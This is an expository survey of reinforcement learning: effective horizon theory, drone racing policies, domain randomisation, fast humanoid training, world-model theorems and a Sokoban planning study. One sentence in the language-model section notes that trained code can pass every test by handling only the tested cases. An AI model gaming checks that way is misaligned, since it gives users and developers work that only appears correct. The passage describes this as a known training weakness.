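Suppose an agent in a long corridor is 40 squares from a goal and has 100 moves. If it moves at random, fewer than one rollout in 10,000 reaches the goal, so almost every rollout returns zero whichever way the agent steps first. If the reward is shaped using distance to the goal as the potential, each rollout also returns the number of squares by which the agent ended closer to the goal. Stepping towards the goal first raises this number by two on average compared with stepping away. Random movement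 adds noise of about ten squares per rollout, so a few hundred rollouts per action will usually show which first step was better.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, with added rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The correlation between the changes in training time predicted by the effective horizon and the actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The lookahead that ignores later rewards did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, which is more than the typical effect of shaping itself, a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. So the experiment supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

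A pretrained starting policy helps in a different way, by replacing random play with something better. In a deterministic task with a single goal, let p be the smallest chance that the starting policy will reach the goal after an action that leaves it reachable. Then ln(2T)/p rollouts per action are enough. With 4 actions and 50 steps, a policy with p = 1/1,000,000 gives a bound of about 46 billion steps. A policy with p = 1/100 reduces it to 4.6 million, and the bound on the effective horizon falls from about 12 to 5.4. (Pretrained language models can give reinforcement learning the same kind of head start.)

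Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 tasks. The Atari policies were trained to imitate recorded human play, and the Procgen policies were trained on 500 other levels. The effective horizon, recalculated with these policies in place of random play, again predicted the change in training time better than the older bounds. The researchers also kept the starting policies from becoming too deterministic, because if a policy almost never takes a necessary action, its rollouts provide little information about what that action leads to.

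### Tasks that involve chance

GORP learns one fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use when the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the previous action instead of using the one the agent chose. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still covered at least 95% of the range from the lowest possible score to the highest.

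Their algorithm for such tasks, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. To learn what to do at step i, with a lookahead of k, it works as follows:

1. Play m episodes, using the policies already learned for the earlier steps and random actions from step i onwards.
2. Train the network to predict, from the state and action at step i + k − 1, the total reward that followed. This estimates the random policy's Q-function.
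3. Work back to step i with k − 1 rounds of Q-learning on the stored episodes. If k = 1, skip this.
4. Fix the policy for step i as the action with the highest estimate in each state, and go on to the next step.

The network only has to make good predictions for states like those in its training data, which neural networks generally do well. GORP can keep returning to one state, but SQIRL may never reach the same state twice, so it depends on this generalisation.

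The definition of the effective horizon changes slightly. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state. With 4 actions, one step of lookahead and a gap of 0.25, the effective horizon is again 3. Under suitable assumptions about the network, the number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential only in the effective horizon, not in the length of the episode.

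Within 5 million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 random tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. On tasks that SQIRL and PPO both solved, the correlation between their training times was 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN on three and lower than both on two.

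This is good evidence that random exploration followed by a little lookahead can explain much of what these algorithms achieve. However, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues searched for the best k and m separately for each task, and tuned PPO and DQN much less. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding these algorithms, not as a practical replacement for them.

### What the effective horizon leaves out

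The effective horizon depends only on the table of states, actions and rewards, not on what the agent sees. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on the same tasks using either an image or a short list of numbers to describe the state. On a 4 × 4 grid with holes to avoid, DQN scored 0.98 out of 1 with the numbers and 0 with images. In versions of the Atari game Breakout, images usually worked better. The effective horizon is the same for both inputs, so it can't explain either difference.

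Conserva and colleagues also used linear regression to try to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon and two other measures of difficulty. Across all their tasks, the regression explained only 9% of the variation. It explained 60% when limited to agents that received numbers, and 30% when limited to those that received images. The test covered only four families of tasks, and they were predicting regret, not the time needed to find an optimal policy. Still, the results show that a good ranking on BRIDGE doesn't guarantee useful predictions elsewhere.

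The effective horizon also doesn't account for skills that an agent can reuse. In a 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed over 80 million steps because it learned each moment of the game separately. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks had to learn how to hit the ball only once and then applied this throughout the game.

Most BRIDGE tasks last only 10 to 200 steps, and most of the Atari versions allow only two actions per second so that those steps cover more playing time. Longer episodes can be much harder. In Breakout, the upper bound on the effective horizon rises from 4.1 at 10 steps to 17.3 at 50 and 87 at 100. GORP with one step of lookahead beat both PPO and DQN on two of seven full-length Atari games, but these games were too large to calculate the effective horizon. The effective horizon is also of limited use in advance, because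 calculating it requires the full table, and anyone who has the table can already compute the best policy.

The correlations also don't fully explain PPO's behaviour. PPO failed on 24 tasks where acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal, and succeeded on 15 where it wasn't. Tasks with a short effective horizon may also be easy for other reasons.

Finally, the theory covers how many episodes an agent needs to find reward, but not how many collisions occur in them. In a video game, thousands of collisions use up only computing time. A real robot that explored the same way might learn just as fast but crash too often to be acceptable.

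### When the best action looks worst

Random exploration fails badly when a good first action is safe only if skilled actions follow it. Suppose an agent can turn back, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or step onto a narrow ledge. Crossing the ledge takes ten more moves, and at each move only one of the four available actions prevents a fall. Falling gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, while reaching the other side gives a reward of 100. The best policy is to cross, but random play succeeds less than once in a million attempts. Stepping onto the ledge therefore has an average value of almost −1, which makes turning back look better.

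More rollouts don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of an average that favors turning back. GORP needs to look eight moves ahead, which leaves three moves to random play. Random play gets all three right one time in 64, which is often enough to make the average value of crossing positive.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a task can require lookahead over the whole episode. In their example, one sequence of actions gives a reward of 1 at the end, while a different first action gives 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards. Even when only the last action is random, the good sequence averages at most 0.5, so the agent chooses the immediate 0.75. In BRIDGE, the 10-step version of the game Skiing comes close to this. Greedy play is optimal only with eight steps of lookahead, and the upper bound on the effective horizon is the full 10.

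A better starting policy would solve the ledge problem. If the agent made the right move on the ledge 90% of the time, it would cross in about 35% of attempts. Stepping onto the ledge would then have an average value of about 34, and a single step of lookahead would be enough.

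## Simulated practice and direct objectives

Random exploration takes many attempts, and most of the early ones fail. Engineers make this practical by training in a simulator, where a crash requires only a reset and thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once. Model-free learning also works with almost any objective, because it requires only a numerical reward after each step, not a differentiable formula. Designers can therefore reward something close to the task itself, while other methods often need a more tractable substitute.

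In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues used drone racing to find out why a learned policy can beat a carefully engineered controller.

### Three ways to fly a race

A racing drone has to pass through a series of gates in order, as fast as it can. Song and colleagues compared a learned policy for this task with two methods from optimal control, which computes actions from an explicit mathematical model.

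- *Trajectory tracking* first computes the fastest possible flight, which takes hours, and stores where the drone should be at every moment. During the race, MPC keeps the drone as close as it can to this schedule.
- *Contouring control* has a path but no schedule. MPC chooses the speed, trading progress along the path against distance from it.
- The learned policy has neither. It is a small neural network that turns the drone's velocity, its orientation and the positions of the next two gates into thrust and rotation commands. Song and colleagues trained it with PPO.

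At each step, the policy's reward was

r = previous distance to the next gate − current distance − 0.01 × speed of rotation

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. This objective, called gate progress, resembles the reward shaping in the previous section. Over a lap, the progress terms add up to roughly the same total at any speed, so the incentive to hurry comes from discounting, which makes early progress worth more. Lap time would be a still more direct objective, but it gives feedback too rarely to learn from easily.

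All three methods used the same simple rigid-body model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them on that nominal model, on a more realistic simulation of the propellers' aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation, each method flew from 50 random starting positions with a 40-millisecond delay. The tests on the nominal model also varied the drone's thrust and drag. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

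| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three on the nominal model, but the only one that stayed reliable when the model was wrong. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust all the time, so a drone that drifts off course has none left to correct itself. A drone that falls behind schedule also steers toward a point further along the track, and may cut a corner and hit a gate.

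The zeros understate how well trajectory tracking can perform. In earlier work, engineers limited the thrust available to the planner, and the real drone then completed every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it by hand at the track. The learned policy was still about 8% faster than that, without any tuning on the real drone.

### Better objective or better optimiser?

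Song and colleagues tested whether PPO simply finds better solutions than MPC by training PPO on the tracking objective, with the same cost weights as the controller. Given this shared objective, PPO was the worse optimiser, following the schedule less accurately than MPC in both simulators. Both methods flew the nominal lap in about 4.9 seconds, but both failed in the realistic simulation.

They also trained two policies with the same algorithm, one on tracking and one on gate progress, without randomising the physics for either. In the realistic simulation, only the gate-progress policy passed every gate. It had learned to fly nearer the middle of the gates, while the tracking policy stayed close to a line that left little room for error.

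This is good evidence that the objective accounts for much of the difference. Song and colleagues also credit randomised training, which the next part explains, but they report no comparison that isolates its effect. Both may have contributed to the reliability of the policy in the table.

In the drone-racing study, people wrote the rigid-body equations, fitted them to measurements of the real drone, and added its measured delay. The two controllers used the equations during the flight, and the learner used them beforehand, for practice. As with OpenAI's robot hand, the learning algorithm was model-free but practiced in a simulator, which was a model supplied by people, so the study doesn't show that a drone can learn to race without a model.

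Planning with a model can also optimise a direct objective. Song and colleagues write that classic optimal control cannot optimise gate progress, because the objective is not smooth or convex enough for the usual solvers. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) avoided this problem by using a form of MPC that needs no derivatives. At each control step, their planner uses the model to simulate 8,192 random variations of its current plan over the next 0.6 seconds, then averages them, giving much more weight to the better ones. On three simulated tracks, its finishing times were within about 4% of those of a precomputed optimal flight, without using a reference path.

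However, the planner needed extra rules for when to switch gates and a penalty for straying from the current gate. On a small real drone, whose computer could handle only 2,048 variations, the planner took 6.56 seconds, while a conventional contouring controller took 5.84. The simulated tests also used the same dynamics for the planner and the drone, so they do not show whether gate progress would make a planner as robust to model errors as it made the learned policy.

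Other comparisons between learned policies and classical controllers have unfairly favoured learning. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined studies of drones that follow a trajectory. Researchers had often trained the policy on the exact task and given it a preview of the trajectory, while the classical controller had hand-picked settings and no preview. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, data and preview, most of the gap disappeared. The classical controller settled closer to the trajectory, while the learned policy recovered faster from a bad start. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise reports that most direct comparisons favour MPC when the model is known. Some authors found that reinforcement learning did better when the model was poor, but they hadn't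 tried versions of MPC designed to tolerate model errors.

### Domain randomisation

A policy trained in one simulator can come to depend on that simulator's errors. Domain randomisation makes this less likely by varying the simulator throughout training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, a real scene may look like one more variation.

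For a robot's physics, the procedure is usually as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against measurements of the real robot, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes.
2. They choose a range for each quantity that they can't measure well or that may change. For one humanoid robot, *PRIOR* (2026) varied the payload by up to 5 kg either way, the mass of each body part by 20%, and the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5.
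3. At the start of each practice episode, the simulator draws a random value from every range.
4. The agent learns as usual, typically without being told the values. Because its updates average over many slightly different robots, they favour behaviour that works on most of them.
5. The engineers run the finished policy on the real robot, often with no further training.

Suppose a robot travels towards a wall at 6 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 3.6 metres to stop, so a policy that has practised only with these brakes can learn to wait until the wall is 3.6 metres away. If the real brakes slow the robot by only 4 metres per second every second, it hits the wall at about 2.7 metres per second. A policy that has practised with braking rates from 4 to 6 and a heavy penalty for crashing learns to brake at about 4.5 metres. With strong brakes,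 it stops earlier than necessary and loses some time.

A policy with memory can do better because it can brake lightly, observe how quickly the robot slows down, and adjust. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory handled more variation in training and worked better on the real robot.

An agent trained with randomisation still maximises its average reward. If very weak brakes turn up in one episode in 1,000 and the penalty for a crash is 10 points, an agent that brakes too late for them loses only 0.01 points per episode on average, and it may gain more than that from the time it saves. Randomisation makes failures rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay below a set rate.

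In April 2025, a learned policy of this kind won a drone race in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions in a knockout tournament (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). Song and colleagues' drone had also beaten human champions, but it got its position from cameras around the arena, while the MonoRace drone used only its own camera and motion sensors. The team trained several policies with PPO, varying most physical parameters by 40–50%. On the fastest lap, the policy stayed in control even though the forces on the drone sometimes differed from those in the nominal model by more than 30%.

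### Robots that learn to walk in minutes

A graphics processor (GPU) can simulate thousands of robots at once. If 4,096 robots each take one control step of a fiftieth of a second, they add 82 seconds of experience. For several years, PPO was the standard way to use this data, although it discards each batch after learning from it.

*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapts TD3, an actor-critic method that stores and replays transitions, as DQN does. With parallel simulation, very large training batches and careful tuning, the adapted method solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one GPU. Earlier algorithms had failed at many tasks in the same collection after 48 hours. Seo and colleagues suggest that the parallel robots help because their varied experience makes up for TD3's weak exploration.

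Later that year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reported training walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single consumer GPU. The simulated robots walked on rough ground while the simulator pushed them and varied their mass, friction, motor response and delays. The policies also ran on the real robots.

Since then, methods that learn a dynamics model have overtaken model-free ones on speed. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid to imitate a large library of recorded human movements. The method fits a neural network to the simulator's behaviour, then practises in this network, which is differentiable and runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator. PPO has to try random variations of an action to find which ones increase the reward. With a differentiable model, the learner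 can calculate directly how a small change to each action would affect the reward over the next 32 steps.

After three hours on one GPU, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 movements. A PPO policy that another team had trained for a week on 128 GPUs failed on 179. The two runs used different hardware and amounts of data, but Liao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect imitation, their method reached 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU, and PPO reached 0.72 after 18 hours on eight. The policy also worked on a real robot.

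In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) applied the idea to walking on rough ground and compared their method, XSoma, with FastSAC, a close relative of FastTD3. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same standard at following speed commands.

| Method | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, model-free | One H100 GPU | Not reached in an hour |
| FastSAC, model-free | One H100 GPU | About 9.5 minutes |
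| XSoma, learned model | One H100 GPU | 2.5 minutes |
| XSoma, learned model | Four H100 GPUs | 46 seconds |

XSoma needed an eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC, and its final policy followed the commands more accurately. So far, Bohlinger and Peters have tested it only in simulation. Researchers can also skip the learned model and differentiate through a suitable simulator. On a set of 40 recorded movements, *∇Mimic* (2026) took 5.3 minutes to reach the score that SuperMimic reached in three hours.

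Model-free learning still has an advantage when the objective isn't smooth. For example, a fall is all-or-nothing, so its derivative is useless for learning. Bohlinger and Peters had to use the derivative of a smooth function instead, based on how close the robot's body was to the ground. PPO and FastSAC can use the fall directly, without a smooth substitute.

Even so, engineers who are free to choose the objective may not choose a good one. When Seo and colleagues trained a robot using FastTD3 with a reward that had produced a natural walk under PPO, the robot jerked its arms. Stronger penalties fixed this, but a robot trained using PPO with the same penalties walked too slowly. Fast training helps here mainly because engineers can correct the reward and try again.

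### Language models on tasks with checkable answers

AI companies use policy gradients to train language models on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. This has the same advantages as in drone flight, and some of them are stronger.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Within one answer, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so a learned dynamics model would add nothing. The learner still has to find out which partial answers are likely to end well, which it can do by finishing them and checking the results.

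Attempts take few resources and are easy to reset. The trainer can run thousands in parallel, return to the original question, or continue the same half-written answer in many ways. GORP, the algorithm from the previous section, had to replay its earlier actions to return to a state, but here the trainer only needs a copy of the text.

The checker also provides a more direct objective. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token of existing text. This gives feedback at every token, but it rewards resemblance to the text rather than correctness, much as trajectory tracking rewards closeness to a schedule. A checker rewards a correct final answer, however the model reaches it. Like gate progress, this reward doesn't have to be differentiable.

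One common method samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets a weight of +0.75, and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

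This is why pretraining matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, and a model choosing tokens at random would almost never be right. A pretrained model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16. Pretraining thus shortens the effective horizon described in the previous section.

A checker can still be a poor substitute for the real goal. Code may pass every test by handling only the tested cases, and faulty reasoning may produce a correct final number. The other advantages also weaken once the model's actions affect anything beyond its own answer. When it sends an email or changes a live database, the next state depends on other people and programs, and the trainer may not be able to undo the action. Developers can let the model practise in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of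 the software. But a sandbox is another simulator, so its usefulness depends on how well they built it.

### When practice is costly, irreversible or unrealistic

Song and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Agile Robotics*, attribute the recent progress in robot learning mainly to faster GPUs rather than better algorithms. They note that researchers may fall back on imitating examples where computing power can't speed up data collection. A real robot practises at normal speed and needs someone to set it upright after a fall. OpenAI's robot hand, which had 100 years of simulated practice, could never have learned by practising in the real world. Some tasks take a lot of computation even in simulation. *OmniContact* (2026) reports that training a humanoid to carry boxes, push suitcases and move balls took about 36 hours on four GPUs.

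Song and colleagues also relied on being able to undo mistakes. Early in training, most flights ended in a collision with a gate or the ground. The simulator restarted each drone in mid-air, at first hovering between two gates and later in states from earlier successful flights. On a real track, each of those collisions could have destroyed a drone. (A later section covers agents that must avoid violations while they are still learning.)

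An unrealistic simulator is harder to notice, because the policy may do very well in it. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their racing policies 100 times in simulation, with all parameters varying by 30%. The average lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates predicted the real ones less well. The simulator didn't reproduce the real drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. One policy crashed on two of its seven real flights because sharp turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its measuring range.

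Randomisation can't fill gaps like these because it varies only the quantities the engineers listed. In Abu Dhabi, the same team also entered a race with four drones in the air at once. Its system could not detect other drones, and its drone flew into one of them.

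## Predictive knowledge inside model-free agents

Model-free methods don't train an agent to predict the next state, but the agent may learn to anyway if that helps it earn reward. A network that decides when a drone should turn might internally compute where the drone is about to be. If every successful agent contained such a predictive model, perhaps it could use the model to satisfy constraints, and designers wouldn't need to train a separate one.

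Whether a model-free agent contains a model depends on what counts as one. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, from learned simulators to policies that capture the environment's behaviour only implicitly.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input.

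The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either on the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several of these in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.04, it must succeed at least 48% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

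Either-or goals allow a researcher to question the policy. Suppose a robot slips 30% of the time when it drives over a wet ramp, and the researcher wants to recover this figure. The robot's goal is to do one of the following:

- press button A, then cross the ramp 100 times and slip at most k times
- press button B, then cross the ramp 100 times and slip more than k times.

The researcher only needs to see which button the robot presses. If k = 20, the first option has about a 2% chance of success, so a competent robot presses B. If k = 40, the first option has about a 99% chance, so it presses A. As k increases, an optimal robot switches from B to A at k = 30, which gives an estimate of 30/100. Doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

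An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Theorem 1 limits the resulting error. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The longer-term the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurately a model of its environment can be recovered from its policy. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because an agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have learned a model, however it was trained.

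The method was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

The goals must involve more than one step. Theorem 2 shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even though its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Intuitively, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, whether its chance of success is 90% or 9%.

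Theorem 1 also doesn't apply to an agent with a single task. The proof uses about n different goals for each transition, while the racing drone in the previous section had only one. The drone's success therefore doesn't prove that its policy contains a model of its own flight.

### What a competent agent need not know

Suppose n − 1 = 100 and δ = 0.04. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error bound is about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.43 and 0.57. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.0046, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true value. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value for this rarer transition, the agent would have to master goals with a depth of about 208,000.

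The bound is loose, and an optimal robot's answers also don't distinguish between chances of slipping below about 0.7%. At those chances, the robot will probably cross the ramp 100 times without slipping, so it presses A for every k, whether the chance is 0.6%, 0.1% or zero.

Rare transitions can matter a great deal for safety. An action with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident has about a 63% chance of causing at least one if the robot repeats it 1,000 times. Yet an agent can achieve all the goals in the theorem, within its permitted failure rate, without knowing that the accident is possible. (Rare accidents are also hard to estimate by counting them in episodes, as a later section explains.)

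The theorem also doesn't cover irreversible failure, because it assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof needs this assumption so that the robot can return to the ramp after each crossing, even if it slipped. If a slip destroys the robot, it can't make the remaining crossings. The robot may still have learned that the ramp is dangerous, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

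### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the full state. Random choices can hide what an agent knows. With δ = 1/2, the robot could flip a coin between A and B every time and still meet the standard, so the extension requires a failure rate below 1/2.

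The new bound has extra terms proportional to 1/n, which don't shrink when p is small. With 100 crossings and δ = 0.04, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 rises to about 0.019, or 19 times the probability.

The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. After pressing the better button, the robot can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has crossed the ramp 100 times. It doesn't have to see the ramp, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. It needs to know the probability only to choose the button. Cifuentes notes that if the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An extreme example is an environment where every state looks the same.

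Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough to recover a model. One such goal gives the robot a choice between slipping on the next crossing and making m crossings in a row without a slip. But if the chance of slipping is 0.001, an optimal robot chooses the safe crossings for every m up to about 6,900, just as it would if it could never slip.

Real agents may not meet the original theorem's standard at every depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study suboptimal, deterministic policies that choose each action from only the current state and goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, such a policy exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

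For common transitions, this gives a tighter bound. With n = 101 and δ = 0.04, the new bound is about 0.016 for a transition probability of 0.5, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. For a probability of 0.001, the new bound is about 0.0054, more than five times the probability itself. The certification procedure also requires the true probability as an input, so engineers could use it only to check whether an agent has learned about a hazard they have already measured.

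Both extensions still assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, so neither covers irreversible failure.

### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Researchers can also look inside an agent's network to find out whether it uses predictions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The environments in the theorems don't include such irreversible mistakes.

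The agent, called DRC, is a neural network with three layers of memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the network updates its memory three times before each move. It learned by a model-free method from 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would keep track of the direction from which it will next step onto each square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the network's memory. A probe that used only the memory's 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that used the puzzle. The memory therefore contains information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier can't get from the puzzle.

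When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each kind and the results of adding random patterns of similar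 size.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box along the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans cause the agent's behaviour and don't merely accompany it.

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its network had 15 more updates. With these extra updates, the probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately, and the agent solved some levels that it otherwise failed. In snapshots from the first 50 million moves of training, this benefit grew as the plans became easier to detect.

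Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other game and one other type of network. But DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the same layout as the game's grid. It remains unknown whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Marking squares as "never" is a little like adding a forbidden zone after training, but the edits failed in up to 10% of the walking levels and up to 44% of the box-pushing levels, depending on the layer. The plan the probes detect also covers only what the agent expects to do. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent made a move it wasn't considering, which the agent would need to know to choose a safe alternative.

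### Learning to predict without planning

Designers can also add prediction to an agent's training on purpose. MR.Q, which Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, is an actor-critic method that treats prediction as a side task:

1. An encoder turns the observation into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, then combines it with an action.
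2. From the result, the network predicts the reward, the next embedding and whether the episode will end. It feeds its own predictions back in to look up to five steps ahead. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors.
3. Other networks learn the Q-function and the policy from these embeddings, using real transitions from the agent's memory.

MR.Q never uses its predictions to choose actions or generate practice data. Fujimoto and colleagues classify it as model-free, although it is a borderline case because it learns a kind of dynamics model.

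Prediction helps partly because it gives the encoder a steadier signal than the Q-function's shifting targets: each transition shows what reward and observation really followed. There is also a mathematical connection. Let z be the embedding of a state and action. Suppose the expected reward is z·w for some list of weights w, and the expected next embedding under the policy is zW for some matrix W. Then the value is also a linear function of z:

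Q = z·(w + γWw + γ²W²w + …)

An encoder that makes rewards and next embeddings easy to predict also makes values easy to learn. These conditions hold only approximately in practice, so MR.Q uses a nonlinear network for its Q-function.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 tasks with the same settings throughout. Two of the methods they compared it with use a learned model more directly. TD-MPC2 plans with its model, and DreamerV3 uses its model to generate practice data. The table shows average scores on three of the four benchmarks. In Gym, a score of 1 matches TD3, the method that FastTD3 adapted. In DeepMind Control, the maximum score is 1,000. The last column shows how removing the prediction task changed MR.Q's score.

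| Benchmark | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | PPO | MR.Q without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 walking and running tasks | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 | −0.56 |
| DeepMind Control, 28 tasks, numerical input | 835 | 783 | 530 | 254 | −190 |
| DeepMind Control, 28 tasks, image input | 602 | 492 | 463 | 110 | −70 |

On the fourth benchmark, 57 Atari games, DreamerV3 beat MR.Q, but with a model 40 times as large. Without prediction, MR.Q's score also fell there, by 0.78 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

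*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a single MR.Q agent, trained on 200 tasks at once, with Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model. MR.Q learned faster, but both finished with similar scores. When training continued on 28 new tasks, one at a time, MR.Q reached an average score of 0.62 and Newt 0.55.

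Plain TD3, which has no encoder and no prediction task, also matched or beat Newt on the four groups of tasks where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it, so the comparison with Newt doesn't show that prediction was responsible. The comparison with TD3 is better evidence, because MR.Q beat TD3 in three of those groups and roughly tied in the fourth. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to tasks with long horizons.

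### When an agent can consult its model

To check a limit before acting, an agent needs predictions of the restricted quantity for any action it might take, including actions its policy would not choose.

MR.Q already has a predictor that accepts any action, so the predictor can be used for planning. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding MPC with a three-step lookahead lowered MR.Q's scores, on one task by 107 points out of 1,000. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which usually benefited from the same planning procedure.

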